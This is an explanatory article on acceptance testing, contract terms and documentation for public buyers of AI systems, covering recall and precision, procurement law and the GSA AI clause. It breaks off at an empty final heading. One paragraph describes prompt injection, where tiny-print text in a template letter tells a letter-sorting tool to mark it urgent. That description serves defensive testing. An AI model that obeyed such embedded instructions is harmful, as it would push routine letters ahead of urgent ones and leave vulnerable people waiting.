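# Acceptance testing and sign-off criteria for procured AI systems

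## What is acceptance testing, and why do learned systems strain it?

Acceptance testing is how a buyer decides whether a delivered system meets the contract. The practice comes from engineering, where buyers check machine parts or batches of chemicals against a specification before taking them, and it later spread to software. If the system passes, the buyer gives acceptance, a formal statement that the delivery meets the contract, with legal effects on payment and remedies. Whether the system may be used is a separate, internal decision called authorisation to use. An agency can accept a tool that meets the contract and still keep it switched off, or allow it only for certain purposes. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person gives acceptance, authorisation to use, or both.

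Public bodies and companies now buy systems that learn their behaviour from data rather than follow programmed rules. Their existing procedure for accepting software rests on assumptions that these systems do not meet.

Acceptance testing is easy to confuse with the checks before and after it. Bid evaluation comes first, when the buyer has little more than proposals to assess. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) tell evaluators to ask, for instance, whether bidders have addressed bias in the data and whether their governance meets the buyer's requirements. The answers help the buyer choose a supplier, but the system they describe may not exist yet.

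The National Research Council's *Acceptance and Testing* (2010), a chapter on how the US Department of Defense buys information technology, distinguishes developmental testing from operational testing. In developmental testing, the developer's staff operate the system, generally in benign laboratory conditions, and the results go to the office that manages the programme. In operational testing, an independent agency tests the system with typical users in realistic conditions. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many of the methods researchers have devised for testing machine learning models do not suit US defence purchases, because one organisation develops the system and another has to test it.

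Monitoring starts after launch and asks whether the system still performs as it did. By then the buyer has usually paid.

### The sequence for ordinary software

GCA's *Call-Off Schedule 13 (Implementation Plan and Testing)*, a standard contract schedule from the British government's purchasing agency, contains nearly the whole classic acceptance testing sequence. It assumes a set of written requirements, each with acceptance criteria, which are conditions fixed before testing that the system must meet to pass. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019), from the international board that certifies software testers, defines acceptance criteria as measurable statements that are either true or false. A criterion could be "The system rejects a claim form that has no date of birth", but not "The system handles claims well".

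The test cases come from the criteria. Under the GCA schedule, the supplier sends the buyer a test plan at least 20 working days before a test, naming the requirements under test and the criteria for success. A detailed specification with scripts, test data and expected results follows at least 10 working days before the test. ISTQB recommends tracing each requirement through its criteria and test cases to any defects, which makes it possible to see which requirements have no test.

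The supplier runs the acceptance tests, and must put the system through its own quality control first. The buyer may send witnesses to check that the supplier follows the plan and to raise issues. The witnesses may also write their own report, but they may not carry out any tests.

The supplier and buyer then grade each problem from Severity 1 (the user cannot continue using a component and cannot recover) to Severity 5 (a minor fault that needs no workaround). Whether a practicable workaround exists separates Severity 2 from Severity 3. The buyer must refuse the delivery if any Severity 1 or 2 problem is unresolved. For the milder grades, the test plan sets a maximum number of problems. At or below that number, the buyer must pass the delivery. Above it, the buyer may still pass the delivery on condition that the supplier carries out an agreed repair plan. The supplier fixes what failed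 and resubmits it, and the buyer can recover the reasonable extra cost of retesting. At the end, the buyer signs a Satisfaction Certificate, and the supplier may send its invoice.

All of this works because a defect in ordinary software can usually be reproduced and traced to specific code. Someone can write down the expected result, show that the software produced a different one, correct the code, and rerun the same test to confirm that it passes.

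### An example, and how to count errors

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 letters a year, of which 5,000 (5%) are urgent because, for example, the writer is about to lose their home or mentions suicide. Clerks sort the letters by hand and miss 4% of the urgent ones, about 200 a year. The agency buys a tool built on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to process and produce language. The tool checks every letter and flags those it classifies as urgent.

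The example has a real counterpart. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a November 2025 public record from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a tool that scans about 25,000 letters and documents a day and lists people who may need urgent help. Developers, mainly from the consultancy Accenture, built it around BART, a language model from Facebook.

A tool like this can go wrong in two ways. It can flag a letter that is not urgent, which is a false alarm, or pass over one that is, which is a miss. Two measures follow, where a hit is an urgent letter that the tool flags:

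- Recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of urgent letters that the tool catches. The clerks' recall is 96%.
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of flagged letters that really are urgent.

Accuracy, the share of all letters sorted correctly, is close to useless here, although people tend to look at it first. A tool that never flagged anything would sort 95% of the agency's letters correctly.

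Real values are available for another of the department's tools, which flags online messages from benefit claimants who may be at risk of harm. It is a simpler statistical model that weighs words and phrases, and the department built it in-house. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (October 2025), it handles about 2 million messages a month, and in 2024 its recall was 79.7% and its precision 15.3%. So it missed about one urgent message in five, and roughly 85 of every 100 flags were false alarms.

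DWP regards precision this low as normal for a rare outcome, and a simple example shows why. If 100 of 10,000 messages are urgent, a tool that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of the other 9,900 raises about 445 false alarms. Its precision is then about 15%, although it has classified more than 95% of the non-urgent messages correctly. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of urgent cases in the test sample.

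Both measures also depend on which examples the testers use. A model learns from training data, and developers hold back other examples, called test data, to check how it performs on material that was not used in training. For the message tool, the department used 80% of its examples for training and 20% for testing. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) adds a third set for tuning the model between those two stages, so that the test data are not used until the end.

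The letter scanner shows why this separation matters. The team had at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. DWP reports that it used these documents to test the classification and also to calibrate the confidence thresholds above which the tool flags a letter. It also reports that the model performed on the test data without failure. Because the same documents helped to set the thresholds, a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on 25,000 real letters a day. Staff later reviewed the outputs daily in a controlled live setting, which probably produced more useful evidence.

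### Which assumptions fail

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) sets out three premises of ordinary practice in the software development lifecycle (SDLC): the same input gives the same output, the code alone determines what the system does, and testing the code against a specification assures its quality. Learned systems violate all three, which creates five problems for a buyer who has to sign off on one.

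Nobody can write a complete definition of "urgent". The agency can give examples and some rules of thumb, but the tool's working definition comes from the data. According to ISTQB's AI syllabus, requirements for many such systems begin as vague goals and reach the system implicitly, through training data. A tester then has no rule to trace a test case back to, and usually has to rely on human judgement, which can be patchy, for the right answer. In the data behind the message tool, the urgent labels came from support agents who had looked only at messages containing certain key words. DWP acknowledges that some urgent messages may therefore be recorded as non-urgent. If the tool correctly flagged one of those in a test, the test would count the flag as a false alarm.

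A team in Brazil spent 15 months on a model to sort citizens' policy proposals by theme. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from the project's files and found that the team had recorded only 38 of them as such. It had recorded none of the 17 criteria for the project's success. One participant expected a high hit rate but admitted that nobody had defined what that would be. The case is not a typical purchase, because the AI work lay outside the agreed work plan. A buyer with an invoice to pay would presumably have written more down.

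Vague requirements are older than machine learning. The National Research Council concluded in 2010 that users of ordinary systems can hardly specify the details before they have tried a running version. But once those users decide what they want, a programmer can turn the decision into a rule and a tester can check it. When an agency wants a system to identify urgent letters, some cases will remain borderline however carefully it defines "urgent".

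The next difficulty is that everyone knows before the test begins that a learned system will make errors. Under the GCA grading, a missed suicide letter could well count as Severity 2, and one such issue is enough to block the certificate. On that reading, no letter-reading tool would ever pass, and neither would the clerks. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance for financial firms from an open-source software foundation, allows a system built on a language model to pass with fewer than 100% of its test cases correct. The criterion can still be true or false, but it has to be about a rate ("recall is at least so much") rather than about each case.

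A rate brings uncertainty with it, since the buyer sees only a sample of what the tool will do. Alenezi calls a test sound at level δ if

Pr(accept | the system is outside the agreed limits) ≤ δ,

so that even a sound test will now and then pass a system it should have failed. How small δ can be depends on the number of test cases. Many current methods do not get as far as posing the problem: according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), they often lack any criterion for when testing is finished, and sometimes it is not even clear when a tester should reject the system.

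Repair also works differently in a learned system. When the tool misses a letter, the supplier can retrain the model or move a threshold, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Either change may alter the verdict on letters the tool had got right, so the buyer learns little from rerunning only the failed case.

A test result also depends on the inputs that produced it. A payroll program adds up wages the same way in December as in June, but the letter tool's recall depends on the particular body of letters it is measured on, and the letters change when a new benefit comes in or rents jump. Alenezi points out that a system can leave the limits within which the buyer accepted it even though nobody has changed any part of it, an effect known as drift. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) treats exhaustive testing as infeasible because behaviour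 may vary across inputs and operating conditions. The GCA schedule already requires the supplier to state how far the test data match live data, which is one detail among many for a payroll program but largely determines how far the buyer can rely on the letter tool's result.

A learned system may also reach different verdicts when it reads the same letter twice. Some systems use random numbers by design, and ISTQB notes that even the output of a large neural network with fixed settings can vary slightly because of rounding and the way hardware splits up the work. Text output may be worded differently each time but mean the same thing, so FINOS advises checking that a response contains or leaves out certain information instead of looking for an exact match.

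Retests are hard to interpret when a system can give different answers to the same input. If a case fails on Monday and passes on Thursday, the supplier may have fixed something, or the output may have varied by chance. A witness who watches a single run cannot tell which. The problem varies between learned systems. A small model like the one behind the message tool should give the same answer every time.

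Finally, the system may change after sign-off even if the buyer does nothing. The supplier, the firm that contracts with the buyer, often resells a model that another firm, the model developer, made and runs on its own servers. ISTQB describes many chatbots as fixed while they run but updated periodically, and says that an updated system typically counts as a new one and needs a fresh round of testing. Parts other than the model can change too. Alenezi treats a system's behaviour as the combined product of its code, data, feature definitions (the rules that turn raw data into model inputs), model weights, prompts and execution environment. The buyer of a hosted tool may control none of these.

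Suppliers can update both ordinary cloud software and AI models remotely. A new release of a payroll program usually changes functions that its maker can list, but a new model can change the result for any letter. The UK government told buyers in 2020 to plan for "lifespan testing, not a one-time decision". Without such a plan, the benefits agency could test one model in March and be using a different one to read its post by June, under the same product name and certificate.

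## What does acceptance commit the buyer to?

A buyer can refuse a faulty system and keep its money. Once the buyer accepts the system, it owes the price and can recover any of it only by proving that the supplier broke the contract. The parties can change most of these rules by agreement, so the rules matter most when the contract doesn't cover an issue. A contract written for ordinary software may well not cover error rates.

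### The law of goods

The starting point in American law is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that every state except Louisiana has enacted. Article 2 applies to goods, and in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991) a federal appeals court held that software can be goods. Under section 2-601, a buyer may reject a delivery that fails "in any respect" to conform to the contract, although section 2-508 often lets the seller fix the fault and deliver again.

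Under section 2-606, a buyer can accept goods in several ways. After a reasonable opportunity to inspect them, it can tell the seller that they conform or that it will keep them despite their faults. It can also accept by failing to reject the goods in time, or by doing something inconsistent with the seller's ownership, such as building them into its own product. A buyer can therefore accept goods in law without anyone signing for them.

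Under Section 2-607, the buyer must pay the contract rate for whatever it has accepted. In federal contracts, payment is generally due 30 days after acceptance or receipt of a proper invoice, whichever is later.

Acceptance can also transfer the risk of loss, which in law means physical loss or damage, not the chance that the system will make mistakes. This risk usually passes on delivery, but if the delivery is faulty, section 2-510 leaves it with the seller until the seller cures the fault or the buyer accepts. This hardly matters for a model on someone else's servers. The warranty and the contract's limits on liability determine who pays when a letter-sorting tool misses a suicide note.

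Many software contracts start the warranty period at acceptance. If the benefits agency accepts its letter tool in March with a 90-day warranty, the warranty expires in June, before the tool has processed any of the winter's post. Unless the warranty extends to future performance, the code's four-year limit for suing for breach generally runs from delivery, even if the buyer has not yet noticed the fault.

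The main effect of acceptance is that the buyer can no longer reject the goods. It can still claim damages, but it must notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the breach, and it has the burden of proof. Section 2-608 lets the buyer revoke its acceptance only if the fault substantially impairs the value of the goods to it. The buyer must also have accepted either on the reasonable assumption that the seller would fix the fault, or without knowing of the fault because it was hard to discover or because the seller had given assurances. It must revoke within a reasonable time and before the goods change substantially for reasons other than their own faults.

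In federal purchases, the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and any other exceptions in the contract. A supplier who trained a model on the test cases and hid it would very likely fall under the fraud exception. The long-standing version of the clause for commercial products, which covers much off-the-shelf software, is more generous to the government, which can demand repair or replacement after acceptance if it acts within a reasonable time and before the item has substantially changed.

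### Is a high error rate a latent defect?

Federal procurement rules define a latent defect as one that exists at the time of acceptance but that a reasonable inspection cannot discover. A hairline crack inside a casting easily fits this definition, but an AI system's error rate is harder to classify, and it is uncertain how a court would treat one.

Suppose the agency's contract requires a recall of at least 96%, the rate its clerks achieve. The acceptance test uses 50 urgent letters, and the tool passes if it flags at least 48 of them. A tool with a true recall of 90% has about an 11% chance of passing. If the agency accepts such a tool, it will miss about 500 urgent letters a year instead of 200, and may not find out until months later, when it audits a sample of the letters that the tool did not flag.

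The fault existed at acceptance, so the first half of the definition is met. The supplier would contest the second half, because the agency had thousands of old urgent letters on file and chose to test 50. A test of several hundred would very probably have exposed a recall of 90%. The agency could answer that both sides had agreed on the test in the contract, which makes it reasonable by definition. This argument seems weaker the more easily the agency could have run a larger test. It is stronger for rare kinds of letter, where nobody could have collected enough examples beforehand.

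Other causes of the same error rate lead to different answers. If the tool's recall was 96% in March and fell because a new benefit changed what people write about, there was no defect at acceptance. If the supplier replaced the model in May, the March acceptance does not establish whether the new model meets the contract. An agency that sees only a recall of 90% in September cannot tell these cases apart. To prove a latent defect, it would need the test letters, the tool's outputs on them and, ideally, a working copy of the version it accepted. A buyer of a hosted service may not be able to get that copy once the model developer has retired the model.

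The wording of the contract can settle the question in either party's favour. If the supplier promises only that the tool will flag 48 of 50 letters in the acceptance test, a tool that does so conforms, and poor recall in service is not a defect. If the supplier also warrants recall of at least 96% on the agency's live post, measured each quarter on a random sample, the agency can claim for a shortfall without having to show what was true in March. The acceptance criterion determines whether the supplier has delivered, and the warranty covers performance after that.

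A right to monitor can count against a buyer that doesn't use it, because the time for complaining runs from when the buyer *should* have discovered the breach. If an agency may test every quarter but never does, the supplier can argue that the agency should have complained after the first quarter. Similarly, under section 2-316 of the code, a buyer that examined the goods or a sample as fully as it wished before buying, or refused to examine them, gets no implied warranty against faults that the examination ought to have revealed.

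### When the purchase is a subscription

Buyers often pay for access to a learned system as a hosted service and never receive a copy. It is doubtful whether Article 2 applies to such a contract, and a court may well treat it as a services contract governed by general contract law. The buyer then loses the right to refuse performance over even a small fault. If the supplier has substantially performed, the buyer must pay and can claim damages for the shortfall. It can end the contract early only for a material breach or on grounds the contract provides.

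Acceptance also commits the buyer to less when the system is bought as a service. Each month is a new performance, so an agency that was satisfied with the tool in March can still object to its performance in June. The standard federal inspection clause for fixed-price services fits this better than the one for supplies because it does not make acceptance conclusive. The government can require the contractor to perform again at no extra charge. If that would not cure the defect, the government can require the contractor to take steps to make future performance conform, and can cut the price to reflect the reduced value.

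Repeating the work is a poor remedy for a letter tool. Re-reading June's post in September would find the missed letters, but the people who wrote them would have gone without help all summer. A price cut compensates the agency but not those people. The most helpful remedy is a right to stop using the tool quickly and stop paying for it. The buyer has to write this into the contract, since ordinary law will not provide it for a modest shortfall. The buyer also needs to specify which event starts the subscription fee. If the fee starts when the supplier opens the accounts, the agency pays throughout its own testing.

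### Deemed acceptance, conditions and retests

Many supply contracts treat the buyer as having accepted if it does not object within a set period, often a few days or weeks. Suppliers reasonably want this deemed acceptance because a slow customer could otherwise postpone payment forever. Federal payment rules contain a mild version, used only to calculate interest on late payments. They treat the government as having accepted on the seventh day after a conforming delivery, unless the parties disagree about quality or quantity.

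A short period can work for a payroll program, which someone can run against last month's wages in an afternoon. The benefits agency receives about 3,800 letters in ten working days, of which about 190 are urgent. Staff would have to read every letter the tool had not flagged to find out how many urgent ones it missed. The agency could use old letters instead, but people would still need to agree on which were urgent. A sensible clause starts the period only when the buyer has working access and the documents it needs for the test, and allows enough time to collect and label the cases. The buyer is safest if the clause treats silence as refusal. A supplier who will not agree to that might accept a second written warning before acceptance takes effect.

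Deemed acceptance by use is more troublesome, because a buyer often has to use a learned system in order to test it. DWP's daily live review of its letter scanner is the kind of trial a buyer would want before signing. If a clause treats any "productive use" as acceptance, such a trial could end the buyer's right to reject the system on the first day. The contract should therefore state that acceptance does not include pilots or shadow running (where the system processes live cases but its outputs do not affect decisions). It should also cap the length of the pilot or the number of letters, because otherwise the supplier will be working unpaid.

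Conditional acceptance lets a buyer take a system with known faults if the supplier agrees to repair them by a certain date. The British schedule described earlier allows it for milder problems. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the buyer needs to record the condition, because someone who knowingly accepts faulty goods cannot later revoke acceptance over that fault unless they reasonably assumed the seller would fix it. Retraining a learned system can worsen results that were good before, so the condition also has to cover more than the fault. If the tool does badly on handwritten letters, the condition should require it to pass the whole test again by the agreed date, on letters it has not seen. Until then, the agency can accept the tool for typed letters only and pay a matching share of the price.

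Staged payment limits the damage from a wrong decision. For example, an agency might pay 30% when the supplier has installed the tool, 40% when the tool passes the acceptance test and the remaining 30% after three months in which its recall on live post stays above the agreed level. Tying the final payment to live results gives the supplier a reason to care about them, but the supplier may object because those results depend partly on the buyer. If the agency starts scanning its letters at a lower resolution, recall may fall even though the tool has not changed. The terms for the final payment therefore need to specify what letters and scans the supplier can rely on, and what happens when they change.

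A cure period is the time a supplier has to fix a failed delivery before the buyer may walk away. Retraining and checking a model may take weeks, so a period copied from a software contract can be too short to help either side. The buyer should also control what the supplier learns from the failure. If the buyer hands over every missed letter, the supplier can use them to repair the tool but can also tune it to those letters, which makes them useless for the retest.

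Retests need a limit because each one is another chance to pass by luck. The tool with a recall of 90% had an 11% chance of passing the 50-letter test. If the supplier changes nothing and may try three times, each on fresh letters, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 30%. Unlimited retests of ordinary software mainly take up the buyer's time. For a learned system, the contract could allow one or two retests, require a larger sample or a higher pass mark at each, and refund the buyer after the last failure.

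### What the model terms provide

The main American policy on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies to most federal agencies, for solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 and for extensions of older contracts after that date. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems.

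The memorandum covers procurement from defining requirements through market research, solicitation, award and contract administration to closeout, but has no separate stage for acceptance. Agencies must test proposed solutions before award "to the greatest extent practicable", and OMB recommends demonstrations in conditions close to the intended use, including the characteristics of the agency's own network. After award, the contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year.

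The agency must use data it has defined itself for these evaluations. The data should be as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use, and the vendor should have no access to it. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then monitor them closely and, where feasible, demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

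Testing before award has an advantage over testing at acceptance because the agency is not yet committed and can still buy from someone else. But these tests cover the system as offered, and the supplier may configure the delivered system differently, connect it to other data or use a newer model. An agency that relies on those tests and accepts the system on delivery could be bound to a version it has never tested.

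Agencies can close this gap with tools that OMB mostly encourages rather than requires. OMB strongly encourages performance-based contracts, in which the agency specifies results and leaves the method to the vendor, quality surveillance plans, which set out how the agency will measure those results, and payments tied to those measures. Agencies may also require vendors to correct unacceptable behaviour. OMB's memorandum sets no pass mark or inspection period, and it leaves the consequences of a failed evaluation to the contract. The agency needs a separate authorisation to operate before it deploys the system.

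Other model terms also leave much of acceptance to the buyer. The EU model contractual clauses for AI, which a community of public buyers updated in 2025, have a full version for systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and a lighter version for others. They set out the supplier's duties on matters such as risk management, data, documentation and human oversight, but include no procedure for refusing delivery. Buyers attach them to a main contract, which has to provide the terms on acceptance, payment and liability.

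Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has issued version 2.0 of its AI model clauses, according to the software company Securiti's guide *What You Need To Know About Australia's AI Model Clauses* (Baig, 2026). IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, instead sets out a process for government buyers, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. Buyers still have to turn its steps into enforceable terms.

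### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other federal agencies order, so its standard terms affect much of the government. Unlike M-25-22, GSA's clause 552.239-7001 puts a testing right directly into the contract. GSA took about seven months and two drafts to settle the text.

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 as part of a routine update to its Schedule contracts, under which agencies order commercial products on terms agreed in advance. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, points out that GSA bypassed the usual rulemaking process and left very little time for comments. The draft covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Much of it concerned who owns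 data and where models come from, and it contained no acceptance procedure.

After protests from industry, GSA published a much revised version of the clause on 17 June and received more than 75 comments before comments closed on 3 August. GSA announced the final text on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, and the clause took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through rulemaking, which requires another round of comments. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

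| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any Schedule contract for AI capabilities | Any GSA contract where a large language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Firms behind the contractor | Contractor answers for their compliance | Separate duties for four roles, including model developer and integrator | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
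| Suspension of use | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to put things right | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June draft of the clause as more narrowly tailored because it covered only language models that process government data. But Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the same draft extended beyond the Schedule to all contracts that GSA administers. The final version covers chatbots, agents and document tools built on language models, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October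 2026 note by the law firm Wiley. It does not apply when only the contractor's internal systems use the model. If a US agency bought a tool like the benefits agency's through GSA, the clause would probably cover it. The clause probably would not cover a simpler statistical model like DWP's message tool, although M-25-22 would still apply to it.

The government's right to test the system remained in the clause after both rounds of comment. Under the March text, the government could run automated assessments "at any time using its own benchmarks" on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the contractor had to provide the tools and interfaces. The government owned the benchmarks and test data and did not have to disclose them. An agency placing an order could agree with the contractor to change several parts of the clause, but not the part on testing. The final clause keeps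 the right to test the deployed system, and the assessments may cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses. However, the contractor now has to make only "best efforts" to provide the tools, Zava (2026) reports in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

The words "as deployed and configured" matter most in practice, because a letter tool's behaviour depends on more than the model. Zava, who advises private buyers to borrow from the clause, would exercise the right to test during a pilot, since a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the actual service behaves. The clause also gives the agency access for an acceptance test, and the agency can write into its order that the tool must pass before it is accepted. Without such a term, the agency can measure the tool's recall but has not agreed with the supplier what recall is good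 enough.

The clause also takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button or merely visiting a website. The government would therefore keep its right to benchmark a product even if the supplier's standard licence forbade customers to do so.

The power to suspend use changed in the government's favour. Both drafts let it suspend use until the supplier had dealt with the system's performance problems, which left room for dispute about whether there was a problem and whether it had been fixed. The final text, as Will quotes it, lets the government suspend use "at any time". This would be more useful to the benefits agency than a right to damages, because the agency could return the letters to the clerks the same day. But suspension does not reverse acceptance. The quoted sentence does not provide for a refund or settle whether the subscription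 fee continues during suspension, so an agency would be wise to address both in its order.

The liability cap applies only to what a contractor pays towards decommissioning, the cost of taking the system out of service, after the government terminates the contract for cause. On a $2 million order, the agency could recover at most $500,000 of this cost. In the first two drafts, the contractor was liable only if the system breached the "unbiased AI principles", a set of requirements on truthfulness and political neutrality. The contractor would probably not have been liable for a tool that missed urgent letters but showed no political slant. GSA has since removed most of the language about those principles.

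The clause also requires summaries of a system's intermediate steps and notice of model changes, which raise separate questions about explanation and re-acceptance.

### What suppliers object to

Many of the objections came from firms that sell systems built on other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that several requirements assumed the contractor owned and ran the model, whereas most contractors only integrate or use one and cannot force its developer to disclose information or change its standard terms. The coalition asked for a safe harbour to protect contractors from liability when their non-compliance resulted from a developer's refusal to cooperate. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, also objected that contractors cannot make duties "flow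 up" to the developer.

The agency has no contract with the developer, so if the integrator is excused whenever the developer refuses, nobody answers to the agency for the failure. The integrator chose the model, and can pick another one or charge for the risk. GSA compromised. The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but it now has to use best efforts in vetting its AI subcontractors, and the duties apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for that limit, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

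The objection is much stronger for documents than for test results. An integrator may be unable to find out how a developer trained its model, but it can measure its own tool's recall on a thousand letters without anyone's help, then decide whether to promise 96%. A safe harbour for missing documents would therefore be compatible with a strict acceptance test on the finished system.

Cost is another concern. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed several of the June revisions but still asked for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden (PSC, 2026). An agency that asks for too much may get fewer bidders or higher prices. This risk is hard to judge from the comments alone, because suppliers who want a weaker clause have an incentive to predict it. After the final text appeared, Will (2026) found some of the earlier critics relieved but still worried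 about how the clause would work in practice.

Suppliers also dislike secret tests. The Business Software Alliance wanted the government to judge compliance with the unbiased AI principles by widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke" standards. A supplier cannot build to a standard it has not seen, and it cannot easily contest a failing grade if the agency withholds the evidence. But a supplier can tune its system to published tests, and M-25-22 reduces this risk by keeping the test data from it.

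Each side has a good case about a different part of the test. The agency can publish the measure, the pass mark, the rules for labelling letters urgent and the sampling method, but keep the letters themselves secret. After a failure, it can show the supplier some of the missed letters and replace them before the retest. GSA's June draft moved in this direction by requiring the government to give a supplier specific written notice before the supplier became liable for decommissioning costs. The government also had to provide enough information, in confidence, for the supplier to understand the basis of the decision and try to fix the problem first.

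## What documents and access can a buyer demand?

The supplier of a machine-learning system usually knows far more about it than the buyer who has to sign off on it. Buyers can learn more from documents and from access to the system itself, but the law gives them little automatic right to either. They mostly get what the contract provides, so they have to ask before awarding it, while the supplier still wants the deal.

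### The documents

A model card is a short document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits. It helps the buyer judge whether the model is a sensible basis for the tool, but it is weak evidence about the tool because the developer wrote it before the supplier added prompts, thresholds and filters. Its scores come mostly from public benchmarks, and no public benchmark measures recall on letters to a benefits agency. The buyer can check that the card covers the model version used in the tool, and that neither the card nor the developer's acceptable use policy rules out the planned use.

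A data card describes where the model's data came from, what period they cover, who labelled them and what is missing. It helps the buyer judge whether the system has learned from cases like its own. A good data card for DWP's message tool would disclose that key words were used to select the messages labelled urgent, since the tool may well miss urgent messages without those words. To check a data card, the buyer can ask for a random sample of a few hundred records and have its own staff relabel them. If the staff often disagree with the original labels, the supplier's accuracy figures are based on a different definition of "urgent" from the buyer's.

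Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, called training data the Achilles heel for anyone acquiring an AI-based system. Nagy, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, drew on a two-year project with two package-delivering robots to develop a set of five documents that a contract should require. In them the contractor has to explain whether the training data are real, synthetic or a mixture, and whether an outside party will review them, with reasons if not. One of the documents consists of tables of "missing and sparse" classes, the kinds of case that the data lack or barely contain. For the letter tool, such a table might list 4,000 training letters about rent arrears and six about domestic violence.

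The supplier's test report comes closest to the acceptance decision, because it covers the configured tool and not just the model. The buyer should insist on the raw results, with one row per test case giving the input, the expected answer, the output, the date and the version. Suppose the supplier reports a recall of 97% on 1,000 urgent letters. The rows might show that the tool caught 891 of 900 typed letters (99%) but only 79 of 100 handwritten ones. If 30% of the agency's own urgent letters are handwritten, its expected recall is

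0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 79% = 93%,

which is worse than the clerks' 96%. Nobody could work that out from the headline figure.

The buyer can also spot-check the rows by picking 60 at random and rerunning them on the delivered tool. If 5% of the reported results are wrong, the sample has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. If the tool's output varies between runs, the buyer should rerun any mismatch several times. A rerun will not show whether the supplier chose easy letters, or ran five tests and reported the best. For that, the buyer needs a sealed test set, test cases that the buyer or its tester holds and never shows to the supplier.

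A list of components and upstream models identifies exactly what the buyer is accepting. It should include the model and its exact version, the firm that hosts it, the prompts, any search index or filter, and every other firm involved. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of award, all the AI systems they used, including whether anyone had modified them to comply with rules other than those of the US federal government. A buyer can compare the list with the version identifiers in the system's logs. "The latest version" is not an adequate entry, because it may refer to a different model next month.

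A buyer that accepts a system knowing of a fault has weaker remedies for it later, so a supplier gains by filling the known-failure list with everything it can think of, in vague terms. An entry such as "may produce inaccurate results" gives the buyer nothing to test but may still help the supplier in a dispute. A useful entry describes the kind of input, what the tool does with it, how often this happens, and any workaround. The buyer should test the listed failures and similar inputs, and check the raw test results for unlisted failures. The contract should also state that listing a failure does not relax any acceptance criterion.

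Instructions for use set out the system's purpose, the required inputs, the settings and what staff must do. They matter at acceptance because suppliers often make their warranties conditional on the buyer following them. The simplest check is to have ordinary staff follow them exactly in a trial. Some instructions turn out to be unworkable. For example, if the supplier of the letter tool requires staff to "verify every output", staff would have to read every letter and the tool would save the agency nothing.

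A security test report records who attacked the system, which version they attacked, what worked and what the supplier then fixed. For ordinary software, testers try to break into accounts and servers. A system built on a language model has a further weakness, prompt injection, where text in the input acts as an instruction. For example, someone could post a template letter online with a line of tiny print telling the tool to mark it urgent, and thousands of routine letters based on it would jump the queue. A report that covers only logins and network traffic contains no evidence about prompt injection, so the buyer should read the scope before the findings. The buyer can then try its own injections and repeat the attacks the supplier says it has blocked.

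A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the letter tool, the main claim might be that clerks can safely read flagged letters first. Supporting claims would be that recall is at least 96%, that someone reads every unflagged letter within five working days, and that the office can return to manual sorting within a day. Each claim needs evidence, such as a test report, a staff rota or the record of a drill. Safety cases matter more for authorising use than for acceptance, because they connect the tool's errors to what happens to people whose letters it misses. They are routine in some fields, such as health software in England, where the NHS standard DCB0129 requires makers to produce one.

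Safety cases have a weakness because the people who write them know the conclusion before they start. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the job as paperwork. A buyer can guard against this by asking what would make a claim false and checking whether the evidence would have revealed it.

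### What each level of access can establish

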